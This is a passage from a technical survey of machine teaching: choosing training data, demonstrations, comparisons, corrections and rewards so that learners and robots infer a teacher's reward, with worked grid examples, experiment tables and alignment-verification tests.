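*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) makes this more manageable by giving each example a weight and computing how a small change in that weight would affect the trained model. The method traces the effect backwards through every training step. Storing all the steps would take too much memory, so it stores a few and reruns the training between them to recover the rest.

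With this method, Engstrom and colleagues improved on existing ways of choosing data for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. On a standard benchmark, their gain was twice that of the previous leader. Fine-tuning the language model Gemma-2B on data they selected also gave better results than using the full data set. The same calculation can make training data worse. In an attack on an image classifier, they used it to lower accuracy from 92 to 78 per cent, whereas the best earlier attack had lowered it only to 91.

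Choosing examples during a single training run takes less computation. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces AtteNT, a method that does this for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Every so often, the teacher compares the network's outputs with the correct ones and selects examples with large errors. In the recommended version, the teacher is more likely to choose examples with larger errors but can still choose easier ones.

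Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three language models from 2023 and 2024, each with about seven billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and conversation. They trained each model for five passes, with and without AtteNT, and averaged the results over three runs. AtteNT shortened training from 246 to 213 minutes for LLaMA 2, from 204 to 180 for Mistral and from 228 to 201 for Gemma. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, scores rose from 42.96 to 43.45 for LLaMA 2, from 69.13 to 71.26 for Mistral and from 75.23 to 77.74 for Gemma. Across all five benchmarks, 14 of the 15 scores improved, while LLaMA 2's conversation score fell from 4.58 to 4.49.

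Training on less data saves time however the data is chosen. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the teacher's choice itself makes a difference, using an image model that they trained from scratch. The three subsets in the table follow the same schedule for how much data to use and when to select it again. Higher scores are better.

| Training data | Minutes | Classifying images | Outlining objects | Estimating depth |
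|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,234 | 92.2 | 51.9 | 52.1 |
| Random examples | 966 | 88.6 | 45.3 | 49.6 |
| Only the hardest examples | 972 | 91.8 | 49.5 | 57.3 |
| Harder examples more often | 995 | 92.1 | 52.2 | 58.8 |

Random selection saves the most time but lowers every score. Choosing harder examples more often saves nearly as much time and roughly matches or beats training on all the examples. Using only the hardest examples is less reliable, particularly for outlining objects.

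A large error doesn't always mean that an example is useful, because its label may be wrong or unpredictable. A common remedy is to compare the learner with a second, *reference* model and choose examples on which the learner does much worse than the reference. If both models do badly on an example, there may be nothing to learn from it.

*BLADE* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) connects this remedy to the two-level problem. The teacher chooses a fixed share of the *tokens*, or pieces of text, in a language model's training data so as to minimise the trained model's loss on separate validation data, which takes the place of a known target. Earlier methods use a reference model that stays the same throughout training, so it becomes less useful for choosing tokens as the learner catches up with it. BLADE regularly replaces the reference with a copy of the current learner and gives that copy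 a little extra training, partly on the validation data. The teacher then selects the tokens on which this extra training helped most. Wang and colleagues report that the learner learns faster and achieves better results than with earlier methods.

Language models can also learn from a few examples in a prompt, without changing their weights. The teacher then has no training loss to work with and must allow for errors in the model's reasoning. Telle and colleagues ran a small experiment to see which assumptions about teacher and learner best match what language models do when taught this way.

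## Teaching a reward function by demonstration

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a learner watches someone act and looks for a reward function that would make those actions the best ones available. Someone teaching a reward this way has less freedom than someone teaching a classifier, because the target reward largely determines the teacher's actions. The teacher mainly chooses where to start and which of several equally good paths to take. The starting point can still make a large difference.

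### What one action rules out

The small room below is an example from *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2019), except that a rug replaces the grey cell.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | goal | rug | A |
| Bottom | B | C | D |

The robot can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. It receives a reward of f for each floor cell it occupies, including the goal, and r for the rug. Each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's, and the task ends at the goal. The teacher's weights are f = −1 and r = −5, so the best route from A goes around the rug, through D, C and B.

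The learner doesn't know the weights, but it can add up the features. On the detour, the floor cells come to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561 = 4.0951. On the straight path, they come to 1.81 and the rug to 0.9. If the teacher moves down from A, the detour must be at least as good, so

4.0951f ≥ 1.81f + 0.9r, or r ≤ 2.54f.

The teacher could also have bumped into the wall first, which would have raised the floor total to 4.69. Since the teacher didn't, extra time on the floor can't add reward, so f ≤ 0. A single move therefore gives the learner two constraints.

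In general, let μ(s, a) list the discounted feature totals that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows the teacher's policy. If the teacher takes a* in state s, then for every other action b

w·(μ(s, a*) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0.

With two weights, this constraint's boundary is a line through the origin, and only the weights on one side of it remain possible. With more weights, the boundary is a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and the remaining side is a *half-space*. The weights that lie in all the half-spaces make up the feasible reward set, which Brown and Niekum call the *behavioural equivalence class*.

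The next table shows what the learner can conclude from a demonstration that starts in each cell.

| Start | Path | Constraints on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| B | B, goal | f ≤ 0 |
| Rug | rug, goal | f ≤ 0, r ≤ 0.1f |
| C | C, B, goal | f ≤ 0, r ≤ f |
| D | D, C, B, goal | f ≤ 0, r ≤ f |
| A | A, D, C, B, goal | f ≤ 0, r ≤ 2.54f |

The demonstration from A rules out more possible weights than the other four together. Those four establish only that r ≤ f ≤ 0, so the learner may settle on f = −1 and r = −2. A robot with these weights would cross the rug from A, because the reward for that path is −3.61 and the reward for the detour is −4.10. The other starts can't correct this mistake because none of them offers a choice between a short path over the rug and a longer one around it. From C, for example, both routes to the goal are the same length.

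### The right policy instead of the right weights

No number of demonstrations can reduce the feasible set to a single reward, because rescaled weights always fit too. So do weights of zero, which make every action equally good. Even if the learner knows that f is −1, the complete policy for this room fits rug weights of both −3 and −300.

Brown and Niekum therefore judge the learner by its regret, which they call policy loss and write as

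w*·(μ* − μ̂),

where w* are the teacher's weights, μ* are the expected feature totals of the teacher's policy and μ̂ are those of the learner's. Brown and Niekum state that the loss is zero for every feasible reward that isn't the same in all states, but this can fail on the boundary of the feasible set. With f = 0 and r = −1, both constraints hold and the robot avoids the rug, but staying at A forever is now as good as reaching the goal. By the teacher's weights, a robot that does this scores −10 instead of −4.10. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, exclude such cases by requiring the teacher's action to be strictly better than every action that the teacher considers worse.

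### Choosing demonstrations by volume

*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) introduced an algorithm for choosing such demonstrations. The algorithm draws random weights from a cube, counts how many satisfy the constraints, and adds the demonstration that leaves the fewest. In the room with the rug, if both weights lie between −1 and 1, a demonstration from D leaves an eighth of the possible weight pairs and one from A leaves about a twentieth.

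They tried the algorithm on four navigation tasks. In one, the robot had to reach a star, and one kind of terrain carried a larger penalty than the other. The algorithm chose a start from which the long route around the high-penalty terrain was only just better than the short route across it. In another, there were two equally valuable goals, and the algorithm chose starts near the midpoint between them. It needed more than one demonstration because a single path to one goal could also mean that the robot should avoid the other. With random starts, the learner needed on average 16 times as many demonstrations to do similarly well in the two tasks with one goal, and eight times as many in the two tasks with two goals.

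Cakmak and Lopes proved that their greedy choice of demonstrations removes at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the volume of possible weights that the best set of the same size would remove. The proof assumes a deterministic policy and an accurate measure of volume. The guarantee is fairly weak when the best set is very good. If the best three demonstrations leave 0.1 per cent of the possible weights, the guarantee still allows the greedy three to leave 37 per cent.

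*Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments* (Walsh and Goschin, 2012) extended the teaching dimension to sequential decisions. The teacher can switch between policies to teach different parts of the environment.

Brown and Niekum found several problems with using volume. A small feasible set doesn't guarantee a small policy loss, so the teacher has to find a suitable stopping point for each task. Estimating volume from random points also becomes unreliable when there are many features. The worst problem occurs when two actions are equally good and the teacher demonstrates both, because the learner then gets an equation instead of an inequality. The remaining weights lie on a flat surface with no volume, so the algorithm stops as if it had taught everything. In one of Brown and Niekum's examples, it stops before showing anything about the relative rewards of two kinds of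 cell.

### Choosing demonstrations by set cover

Brown and Niekum's own algorithm, *Set Cover Optimal Teaching* (SCOT), avoids measuring volume. It treats each constraint that the policy imposes as something to cover, just as a classification teacher has to rule out each rival concept:

1. Compute the best policy for the teacher's reward, and the feature totals μ(s, a) for every state and action.
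2. List the half-space constraints from every state.
3. Remove redundant constraints. To test one, leave it out and use linear programming to check whether weights that satisfy the others could violate it. If they can't, it's redundant.
4. Generate one or more demonstrations from each possible start and work out which of the remaining constraints each covers.
5. Repeatedly add the demonstration that covers the most constraints not yet covered, until none are left.

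The robot can act in five cells of the room, and each cell has three alternatives to the best action, which gives 15 constraints. Twelve of them amount to f ≤ 0. The other three are r ≤ 0.1f, r ≤ f and r ≤ 2.54f. When f ≤ 0, the last of these implies the other two. That leaves two constraints, f ≤ 0 and r ≤ 2.54f, and the demonstration from A covers both.

For demonstrations without errors, Brown and Niekum describe SCOT as a "(1-1/e)-approximation to the minimum number of demonstrations needed" to define the feasible set. They prove that the result applies to three standard kinds of learner, because each keeps only rewards that satisfy the half-space constraints. They cite general results on greedy algorithms for the factor itself. However, 1 − 1/e is normally a bound on coverage, not on the number of demonstrations needed to cover every constraint. It means that, with a fixed number of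 demonstrations, the greedy algorithm covers at least 63 per cent as many constraints as the best choice. Under the usual set-cover bound on the number of demonstrations, SCOT might need up to 2.7 times the minimum if no demonstration covers more than eight constraints.

Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random grids, each with 81 cells and eight features. Each demonstration was a single action in a single state.

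| Method | Actions shown | Policy loss | Wrong actions learned | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| Random choice | 17.7 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0 |
| SCOT, keeping redundant constraints | 66.7 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 12.4 |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.97 |

The volume method did badly mainly because it stopped too early, so comparing it with SCOT is weak evidence of which method chooses better individual demonstrations. Random choice is a fairer comparison because it used about as many actions as SCOT. SCOT led to far fewer wrong actions than random choice, but the policy loss from random choice was already small, so most of those wrong actions can't have reduced the reward much.

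SCOT can also be a benchmark for learners that choose their own questions. Brown and Niekum tested several such learners on 100 random grids. After many questions, a learner that asked about the states where it was least certain of the best action did no better than one that asked at random. A learner that asked where its current policy risked the largest loss came close to SCOT, although it didn't know the target.

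Later work applies the same geometry to other teaching problems. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) uses behavioural equivalence classes to choose demonstrations that let a person infer a robot's reward and then its policy. Larian and colleagues extend set-cover teaching to several environments, choosing the environments first, then the feedback. In the rug example, a second room with a longer detour could distinguish a rug weight of −3 from one of −300.

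### A learner that expects good demonstrations

The learners in these experiments treat a demonstration from A and one from B alike, as examples of good behaviour. Brown and Niekum also built a pragmatic learner, which considers why the teacher chose those demonstrations. For each candidate reward, it uses SCOT to find a good lesson of the same length and measures the gap in informativeness between that lesson and the actual one. It then multiplies the usual probability of the demonstrations by exp(−λ · gap), where λ represents its confidence that the teacher chose well. With λ = 0, it becomes an ordinary Bayesian learner.

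In one example, the cells in a row are orange, white or black. After a single demonstration, the ordinary learner considers several policies equally likely. The pragmatic learner favours the policy that treats orange and black as equally good and white as worse. It considers a constant preference for black less likely, because a teacher with that preference could have shown it better by walking along the whole row.

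In a simulated task of sorting balls into bins, the pragmatic learner also learned faster on average across 50 random reward functions. But SCOT chose the demonstrations in that task, so the learner's assumption about its teacher was exactly right. The experiment doesn't show how the learner would do with a teacher who chose starting points for some other reason.

### Adapting to the learner's progress

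SCOT plans the whole lesson in advance, whereas a driving instructor can watch a student struggle with parking and practise that next. Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a teacher who adapts in this way. Their learner starts with some weights w and, for a linear reward, updates them after each demonstration to

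w − η(μ_L − μ_D).

Here μ_D are the feature totals of the demonstration, μ_L are the totals the learner's policy would produce from the same start, and η is the learning rate. If the learner would cross more rug than the teacher did, it lowers the weight on rugs.

A teacher who knows the learner's weights and update rule picks demonstrations by how close each would bring the weights to their target, as Liu and colleagues' teacher did with examples. However, the teacher can only show paths that the best policy would take. Kamalaruban and colleagues proved that the learner's expected reward comes within ε of the teacher's after a number of demonstrations proportional to log(1/ε). This requires that some available demonstration always moves the weights in nearly the right direction, that the learner's kind of reward function can produce good enough behaviour, and that the teacher knows which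 weights produce it. The researchers also point out that a learner this easy to steer is probably vulnerable to harmful demonstrations.

A second, "black-box" teacher doesn't know how the learner updates its weights. After every five demonstrations, it tests the learner five times from each start. It then chooses the demonstration whose total reward differs most from what the learner's policy would earn from the same start.

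Kamalaruban and colleagues tested both teachers in a driving simulation with 40 stretches of road. The learner could already avoid cars and stones, but it had to learn to stay off the grass, away from pedestrians and out of a lane reserved for shared cars. The black-box teacher concentrated on roads with these new features. It taught much faster than a teacher that chose roads at random, and nearly as fast as the teacher with full knowledge.

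The black-box teacher failed when the true reward made driving in the reserved lane good unless police were present. A linear reward can't express this exception, because it can only add a fixed amount for the lane and another for the police. The learner kept making the same mistake, so the teacher kept demonstrating the same kind of road, and the overall result was worse than with randomly chosen demonstrations. The problem disappeared when the learner's reward function also included squared terms.

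### Learners with preferences of their own

A learner may also be able to represent the teacher's reward but be unwilling or unable to act on it. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that shows a vegetarian how to roast a chicken. In the paper, learners try to match the feature totals of the demonstrations while respecting their own constraints.

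Suppose a learner can collect stars worth 1 each or pluses worth 0.9 each, but will spend at most a tenth of its time near stars. We can write a policy as a pair, the share of time spent on stars and the share spent on pluses. The teacher's best policy is all stars, (1, 0). If the teacher demonstrates this, the closest policy the learner will accept is (0.1, 0), which collects nothing for the rest of the time and earns 0.1 per unit of time. If the teacher demonstrates only pluses, (0, 1), the learner can copy this exactly and earn 0.9. The best demonstration is (0.1, 0.9), which earns 0.91.

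The teacher here gets a better result by demonstrating behaviour that is worse by the teacher's own standard, much as exaggerating the label helped with ridge regression.

Tschiatschek and colleagues compared a teacher who ignores the learner's preferences with one who knows them. The table shows each learner's average reward over ten random grids. The first learner has no preferences, and each later one avoids more of the area around the valuable objects.

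| Learner | Teacher ignores preferences | Teacher knows preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.99 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 7.20 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 4.86 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 3.15 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 1.30 |

The second learner avoids only objects near the stars and could still collect pluses for nearly the same reward. It earns almost no reward after learning from the first teacher because that teacher never shows it that pluses are worth collecting.

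A teacher who doesn't know the learner's preferences can infer them from the learner's behaviour. The learner chooses the acceptable feature totals closest to the demonstration. If the acceptable totals form a convex set, none of them lie on the demonstration's side of the plane that passes through the learner's choice, perpendicular to the line between that choice and the demonstration. Each round therefore rules out a half-space of feature totals, just as each demonstrated action rules out a half-space of rewards. Tschiatschek and colleagues also tried a simpler method, in which the teacher aims a little beyond what the learner just did, in the direction of higher reward. In their experiments, both methods quickly did almost as well as a teacher who knew the preferences from the start.

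### Using the constraints as a test

The half-space constraints can also show whether an agent has already learned the right values. Brown and colleagues describe this as a "driver's test" for robots. They call a robot exactly aligned in an environment if every policy that is best under its reward is also best under the human's.

Their test checks whether the robot's weights satisfy the strict version of the constraints, w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) > 0, for every best action a and every worse action b. In the room with the rug, this means f < 0 and r < 2.54f. The tester can check both conditions by asking whether the robot prefers the detour from A to the path over the rug, and whether it prefers going straight to the goal from B to bumping into the wall first. Any robot that passes is aligned in this room, provided it acts optimally for some linear reward over the same features and answers according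 to that reward. But an aligned robot can fail such a test, because if the human is indifferent between two actions, the robot may harmlessly rule out one of them.

How many questions the tester needs depends on what the robot can answer:

- If the robot can report its weights, one question is enough.
- If it can report its reward in a given state, the tester needs at most as many answers as there are features.
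- If it can only compare paths, the tester has to find comparisons that together imply all the constraints. Two were enough in a grid where the robot had to reach a goal on an island without entering the water.
- If the tester can only observe actions, and can't assume that the robot acts optimally for some reward, no finite number of observations can prove exact alignment. A robot that chooses a bad action 10 per cent of the time in some state still has a 12 per cent chance of passing 20 checks there.

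To test robots that reveal only their actions, Brown and colleagues took SCOT's demonstrations, hid the actions, and asked the robot what it would do in each state. On random grids, this test caught nearly all misaligned robots. It took fewer questions than asking about every state where the choice of action matters a lot, because many of those states test the same thing.

People usually can't write down their own weights, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from a person's comparisons. In a driving simulation with simulated people, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them had only six questions, chosen from 100 comparisons. A pilot study with real preferences reached at most 72 per cent accuracy. The pilot was rough, because the researchers supplied the preferences themselves and judged each reward by whether one resulting drive looked reasonable.

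A robot that passes in one environment may still fail in another. Brown and colleagues proved that a tester who can build environments at will needs only two of them to verify a robot for every environment with the same states and rewards. In both test environments, the robot chooses between staying in its current state and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. Suppose the current state is worth 0.6 to the human, on a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1, and the tester allows an error of 0.05. The robot should stay if the gamble has a 55 per cent chance of reaching the best state, and take the gamble if the chance is 65 per cent. If it chooses correctly in every state, its rewards are within 0.05 of the human's on this scale, even if the reward function isn't linear. But the tester must see the robot's complete policy in both environments, so a problem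 with a million states requires about two million answers from the robot.

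## Teaching a reward with comparisons, corrections and stops

A demonstrator must be able to do the task, but judging a robot's behavior is often easier. Larian and colleagues compare demonstrations with three kinds of judgment: comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. In a correction, the person changes the robot's path, and in an emergency stop, the person halts the robot partway.

If the person never makes mistakes, each of these judgments gives one constraint,

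w·(Φ(preferred path) − Φ(other path)) ≥ 0,

where Φ adds up a path's features, with later steps counting less. After a stop, the learner takes the preferred path to be one on which the robot stands still for as long as the original path would have lasted.

The table applies this to the room with the rug, again with f = −1 for floor cells, r = −5 for the rug and a discount of 0.9 per step.

| Feedback | What the person does | Constraints |
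|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Walks from A around the rug | f ≤ 0, r ≤ 2.54f |
| Correction | Redirects a robot that was crossing the rug from A | r ≤ 2.54f |
| Comparison | Prefers starting at B to starting on the rug, each one step from the goal | r ≤ f |
| Stop | Halts the robot at A before it crosses the rug | r ≤ f |

We learn less from the stop than from the correction because standing still for three steps carries a penalty of only 2.71, while the detour carries one of 4.10. A teacher who accepts the larger penalty to avoid the rug must dislike the rug more. The assumed length of the stop also matters. In one of their proofs, Larian and colleagues let the halted robot stand still forever, which would carry a penalty of 10 here. The penalty for crossing the rug is 6.31, so this teacher would let the robot cross if stopping it meant that.

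### A few answers or unlimited answers

Larian and colleagues compared four types of feedback in a small grid with two kinds of cell. They drew random sets of five queries, with only one type of feedback in each set. Demonstrations left the smallest set of feasible rewards, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest set, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops.

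Demonstrations do well at first because each one contrasts the best action with its alternatives in every state along the path. But they show only that the best path is better than the others, not which of two bad paths is worse. In the room with the rug, all possible demonstrations are consistent with any rug weight below −2.54 when f is −1.

Comparisons can rank the bad paths too. Suppose the robot bumps into the wall before taking the detour from A. With four bumps, the path's total reward is −6.13 and the teacher still prefers it to crossing the rug, but with five bumps the total falls to −6.51 and the teacher prefers crossing the rug. These two answers alone put the rug weight between −5.23 and −4.80.

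The reversal doesn't appear at realistic budgets in the experiments. When Larian and colleagues varied the number of random queries from 1 to 20, demonstrations left the smallest set throughout, although comparisons came close from about 15. A teacher who chooses queries carefully could get a different result. The two comparisons with bumps leave about 0.3 per cent of the possible weight directions, while the best demonstration leaves 6 per cent. The finding about small budgets therefore applies to typical feedback of each type, not the best a teacher could give. The experiments also count a long demonstration and a single choice between two paths as one query each, although they may take very different amounts of effort.

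### When comparisons are not strictly better

Larian and colleagues state that unlimited comparisons always leave a strictly smaller feasible set than unlimited feedback of any other type. The basic reason is that a complete ranking of paths also shows which path is best. In the framework of Skalse and colleagues, if one kind of data can be worked out from another, it can't be the less ambiguous of the two.

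The strict version requires that some comparison reveal something the other feedback doesn't already imply, a condition that appears only in the appendix of Larian and colleagues' paper. The condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, and it can fail in ordinary cases. For example, if every task starts in the same state, any two paths share a starting point, so a correction can express every comparison and the two types of feedback leave the same set.

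Ties cause a more serious problem. Suppose a robot can fetch an apple, a pear or nothing, and the teacher values both fruits equally. Demonstrating both best paths shows that the fruits have equal weights. The paper's comparisons include only strict preferences, so they can show that each fruit is better than nothing but not that the fruits are equal. Demonstrations therefore leave a smaller set of possible rewards than comparisons do. The appendix's condition excludes this case because it requires the set left by the other feedback to have some volume, and a set restricted to equal weights has none. Letting people answer "equally good" would also solve the problem.

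A stop must halt a path the robot could take. On a one-way track with a tile followed by a rug, a robot that can't stand still has only one path, so there is no other path to compare it with. Stopping the robot on the tile still shows that the tile is at least as good as the rug.

### What one environment can't reveal

Even unlimited feedback of every type may leave the reward ambiguous if it all comes from one environment. In the two grids below, the robot starts at the entrance and follows one of two one-way corridors to the goal. Each tile has weight t = −1 and each rug square r = −5, with no discount for later steps.

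| Grid | One corridor | Other corridor | What feedback can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 tiles | 2 rug squares | t ≥ r |
| Second | 2 tiles | 4 tiles | t ≤ 0 |

The weights t = 5 and r = 1 fit everything a teacher could show in the first grid. In the second grid, a robot with these weights would take the longer corridor to collect more tiles, which gives the teacher a penalty of 4 instead of 2.

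Larian and colleagues' theorem generalises this. If two paths in the second environment differ in their features in a way that no combination of feature differences between paths in the first environment can produce, some wrong reward fits all feedback from the first environment but conflicts with feedback from the second.

The proof relies on a change in the weights that makes no difference in the first environment. The first grid's corridors both have two squares, so adding the same amount to t and r never changes which corridor is better. Adding 6 to each of the true weights (−1, −5) gives the wrong weights (5, 1). One comparison in the second grid can rule out these wrong weights, which more feedback from the first grid can't do.

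Larian and colleagues also computed the sets of feasible rewards left by optimal demonstrations in 200 random layouts of a six-cell grid. The set was a thin wedge in some layouts and much larger in others, so the layout can greatly affect how far demonstrations narrow down the reward, even when the features stay the same.

### Choosing environments, then feedback

The algorithm of Larian and colleagues, *Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching* (HSCOT), extends the set-cover approach to several environments:

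1. List every distinct constraint that the available feedback could produce in the training environments.
2. Repeatedly add the environment that offers the most constraints not yet covered, until the chosen environments offer them all.
3. Within those environments, repeatedly add the piece of feedback that covers the most remaining constraints.

HSCOT is designed to use as few environments as possible, and then as few pieces of feedback as possible. This order makes sense if setting up a new environment takes a lot of work, but it can require more feedback. If one environment provides ten constraints through ten comparisons, and two others together provide the same ten through two demonstrations, HSCOT selects the single environment and needs ten answers.

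Larian and colleagues tested the algorithm in two domains, a set of six-by-six grids and LavaMiniGrid, where a robot has to reach a goal without touching lava. Each domain had 50 environments with the same true reward but different layouts, and the researchers held out 10 of them for testing. They repeated the procedure with 10 random seeds. For comparison, a uniform teacher gave the same number of pieces of feedback, chosen at random across the environments.

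In the grids, HSCOT led to zero regret on the held-out environments with every type of feedback. In LavaMiniGrid, regret with HSCOT was close to zero. The uniform teacher led to more regret in both domains. The table shows the average number of environments each teacher used.

| Feedback | Grids: HSCOT | Grids: uniform | Lava: HSCOT | Lava: uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
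| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

The uniform teacher used only slightly more environments than HSCOT, so the number of environments can't explain the difference in regret. Larian and colleagues attribute the difference largely to HSCOT's choice of environments. However, the uniform teacher also chose feedback at random within each environment, so the experiment can't separate the effect of choosing environments from the effect of choosing feedback. A teacher with random environments but well-chosen feedback would have been a more useful comparison.

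Stops were the weakest type of feedback for HSCOT. Across all 50 lava environments, they left a mean regret of 0.188, while the other types left none. With the uniform teacher, however, stops did better than comparisons in LavaMiniGrid. Avoiding lava matters most there, and people stop a robot just before it enters lava, whereas two random paths often touch the same amount of it.

These are small simulated worlds with a teacher who knows the true weights, understands every training environment and never makes a mistake. The held-out environments also come from the same distribution as the training ones. HSCOT can't prepare the learner for a kind of environment that isn't in the training set.

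Combining demonstrations with one other type of feedback also brought HSCOT's regret close to zero in both domains. *Mavrl* (2026) addresses the learner's side by inferring a single reward from several types of feedback, with a separate model of how people produce each type. Its rewards were better than those learned from one type alone, and its policies were more robust to changes in the environment.

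### Teaching with rewards and punishments

A teacher can also give the learner a number after each action, as a dog trainer gives treats. Zhang, Bharti and colleagues (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning*, worked out how many steps this takes. Their learner doesn't try to infer what the teacher wants. It keeps a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the long-term reward of each action a in each state s. After receiving a reward ρ and moving to state s′, it changes the value to

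(1 − α)Q(s, a) + α(ρ + γ max Q(s′, ·)),

where α is the learning rate and γ is the discount. It usually takes the action with the highest value, but explores another at random with probability ε.

Suppose α is 0.5, the right action has a value of 0, the best wrong action has a value of 4, and the next state is worth 0. If the learner takes the right action, a reward of 9 raises its value to 4.5, above the best wrong action. The teacher picks 9 for this effect, whatever the action is really worth. If the learner takes the wrong action, a reward of −5 lowers its value to −0.5, below the right action.

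The number of steps depends on how much the teacher controls. In the table, S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the length of an episode, D the number of steps to the farthest state, and p the smallest non-zero probability of any move.

| What the teacher controls besides the reward | Steps needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| States and actions | S |
| States, but not actions | S(A − 1) |
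| Which of the possible next states occurs | on the order of SAH(1/(1 − ε))^D |
| Nothing else | on the order of SAH(1/((1 − ε)p))^D |

With 100 states and four actions, the first teacher needs 100 steps and the second needs 300, because it may have to punish three wrong actions in each state before the learner tries the right one.

The other two teachers must lead the learner to a state before they can teach it anything there. In the worst case, a single random action sends the learner to a dead end for the rest of the episode. If the farthest state is 20 steps away and ε is 0.1, this risk multiplies the third bound by about 8. If each move along the way also succeeds only half the time, the factor in the fourth bound is about 8.6 million.

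Zhang and colleagues give a method that comes close to these bounds. The teacher uses rewards to build a path to a remote state, teaches the right action there, and then works back towards the start, so that later lessons don't destroy a path the teacher still needs. A learner that never explores at random is the easiest to teach, even though it might never find the best policy on its own.

Demonstrations usually take fewer steps, since the learner sees the right action without trying the wrong ones. The results for rewards also assume that the teacher can see the learner's whole table and give rewards of any size. Zhang and colleagues leave open what happens when rewards must stay between 0 and 1, which is closer to what a person with a thumbs-up button can do.

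### When answers are noisy

A person who sometimes makes mistakes can't rule out a reward with one answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the teacher in the room with the rug has a 90 per cent chance of preferring the plain detour to crossing the rug. If the teacher answers five times, the majority answer has about a 99 per cent chance of being right.

The comparisons with four and five bumps were very useful with a perfect teacher, but this teacher gets each one right about 55 per cent of the time, because the two paths differ in total reward by only about 0.2. The teacher would have to repeat each comparison more than 500 times for the majority answer to be 99 per cent reliable. In general, the number of repetitions needed grows as 1/ε², where ε is now the difference in total reward between the two paths.

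Skalse and colleagues point out that error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the options, whereas the frequency of noisy choices also reveals how far apart they are. If a noisy teacher prefers the plain detour to crossing the rug 90 per cent of the time, and the learner knows that f = −1 and β = 1, the learner can infer a difference in reward of about 2.2 and therefore a rug weight of −5.

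For a learner that fits weights to such frequencies, the information in one answer is proportional to p(1 − p) times the square of the difference in features, where p is the probability of choosing the first option. The best pairs therefore have very different features but similar total rewards. An answer about the detour with four bumps gives nearly three times as much information about the rug weight as one about the plain detour. Even so, the learner needs about 125 answers to reach a standard error of 0.2, which is similar to the precision it got from two perfect answers.

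A reward with more features takes more comparisons to learn. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) shows that if only k of d features matter, the best achievable squared error after n comparisons is on the order of (k/n) log(d/k), compared with d/n when they may all matter. If ten of 1,000 features matter, reaching the same error takes roughly 20 times fewer comparisons, ignoring constants.

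The best way to divide the repetitions among pairs depends on the goal. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) want the learner to order every pair correctly. They first find the best division for someone who knows the true reward, as a teacher does, and then approximate it for a learner who doesn't. Pairs that are nearly tied get most of the questions. In an example with d independent comparisons, all but one of them easy, a standard method that ignores how close each pair is needs on the order of d/ε² answers, while theirs needs on the order of d + 1/ε². For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 answers against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

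If the goal is good behaviour, many near-ties aren't worth the effort, because choosing the slightly worse option costs little. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, choose pairs for language models by their effect on the final model. They use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on comparisons without a separate reward model. For n comparisons, they prove that the loss in quality is proportional to

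tr(I Σ⁻¹)/n,

up to constants. Here I measures how strongly each change in the model's parameters affects its answers, and Σ measures how much the chosen pairs reveal about that change. Good pairs are informative about the changes that affect the answers most.

The exact calculation requires the ideal parameters, which a teacher would know but a developer wouldn't. Han and colleagues use the starting model's parameters instead. In their simulations, this worked almost as well, so knowing the ideal parameters helped little in choosing pairs. A teacher's advantage may therefore be much smaller with noisy comparisons than with perfect ones, at least when the starting parameters aren't too far from the ideal ones.

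They also trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model, on 50 or 60 per cent of a pool of 160,800 comparisons. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the model won more often when they chose the pairs with their method than when they chose them arbitrarily. Arbitrary choice is a weak baseline, and the model is tiny by current standards.

Developers can collect fewer human answers by asking another language model to judge, but its errors may follow a pattern. If the judge prefers long answers, and the better answer in a pair is also the longer one, its choice is weak evidence of quality, and repeating the question doesn't help. In *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate the reward and the judge's bias together, and favour pairs that remain informative after allowing for the bias. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare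 chatbots' answers, this lowered average regret by 29.1 per cent across 17 judges, compared with a similar method that ignored the bias when choosing pairs. The method has to learn the form of the bias from earlier human and judge answers, and Du and colleagues show that errors at this stage can make its choice of pairs worse than the simpler method's.

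## How people choose feedback when they teach

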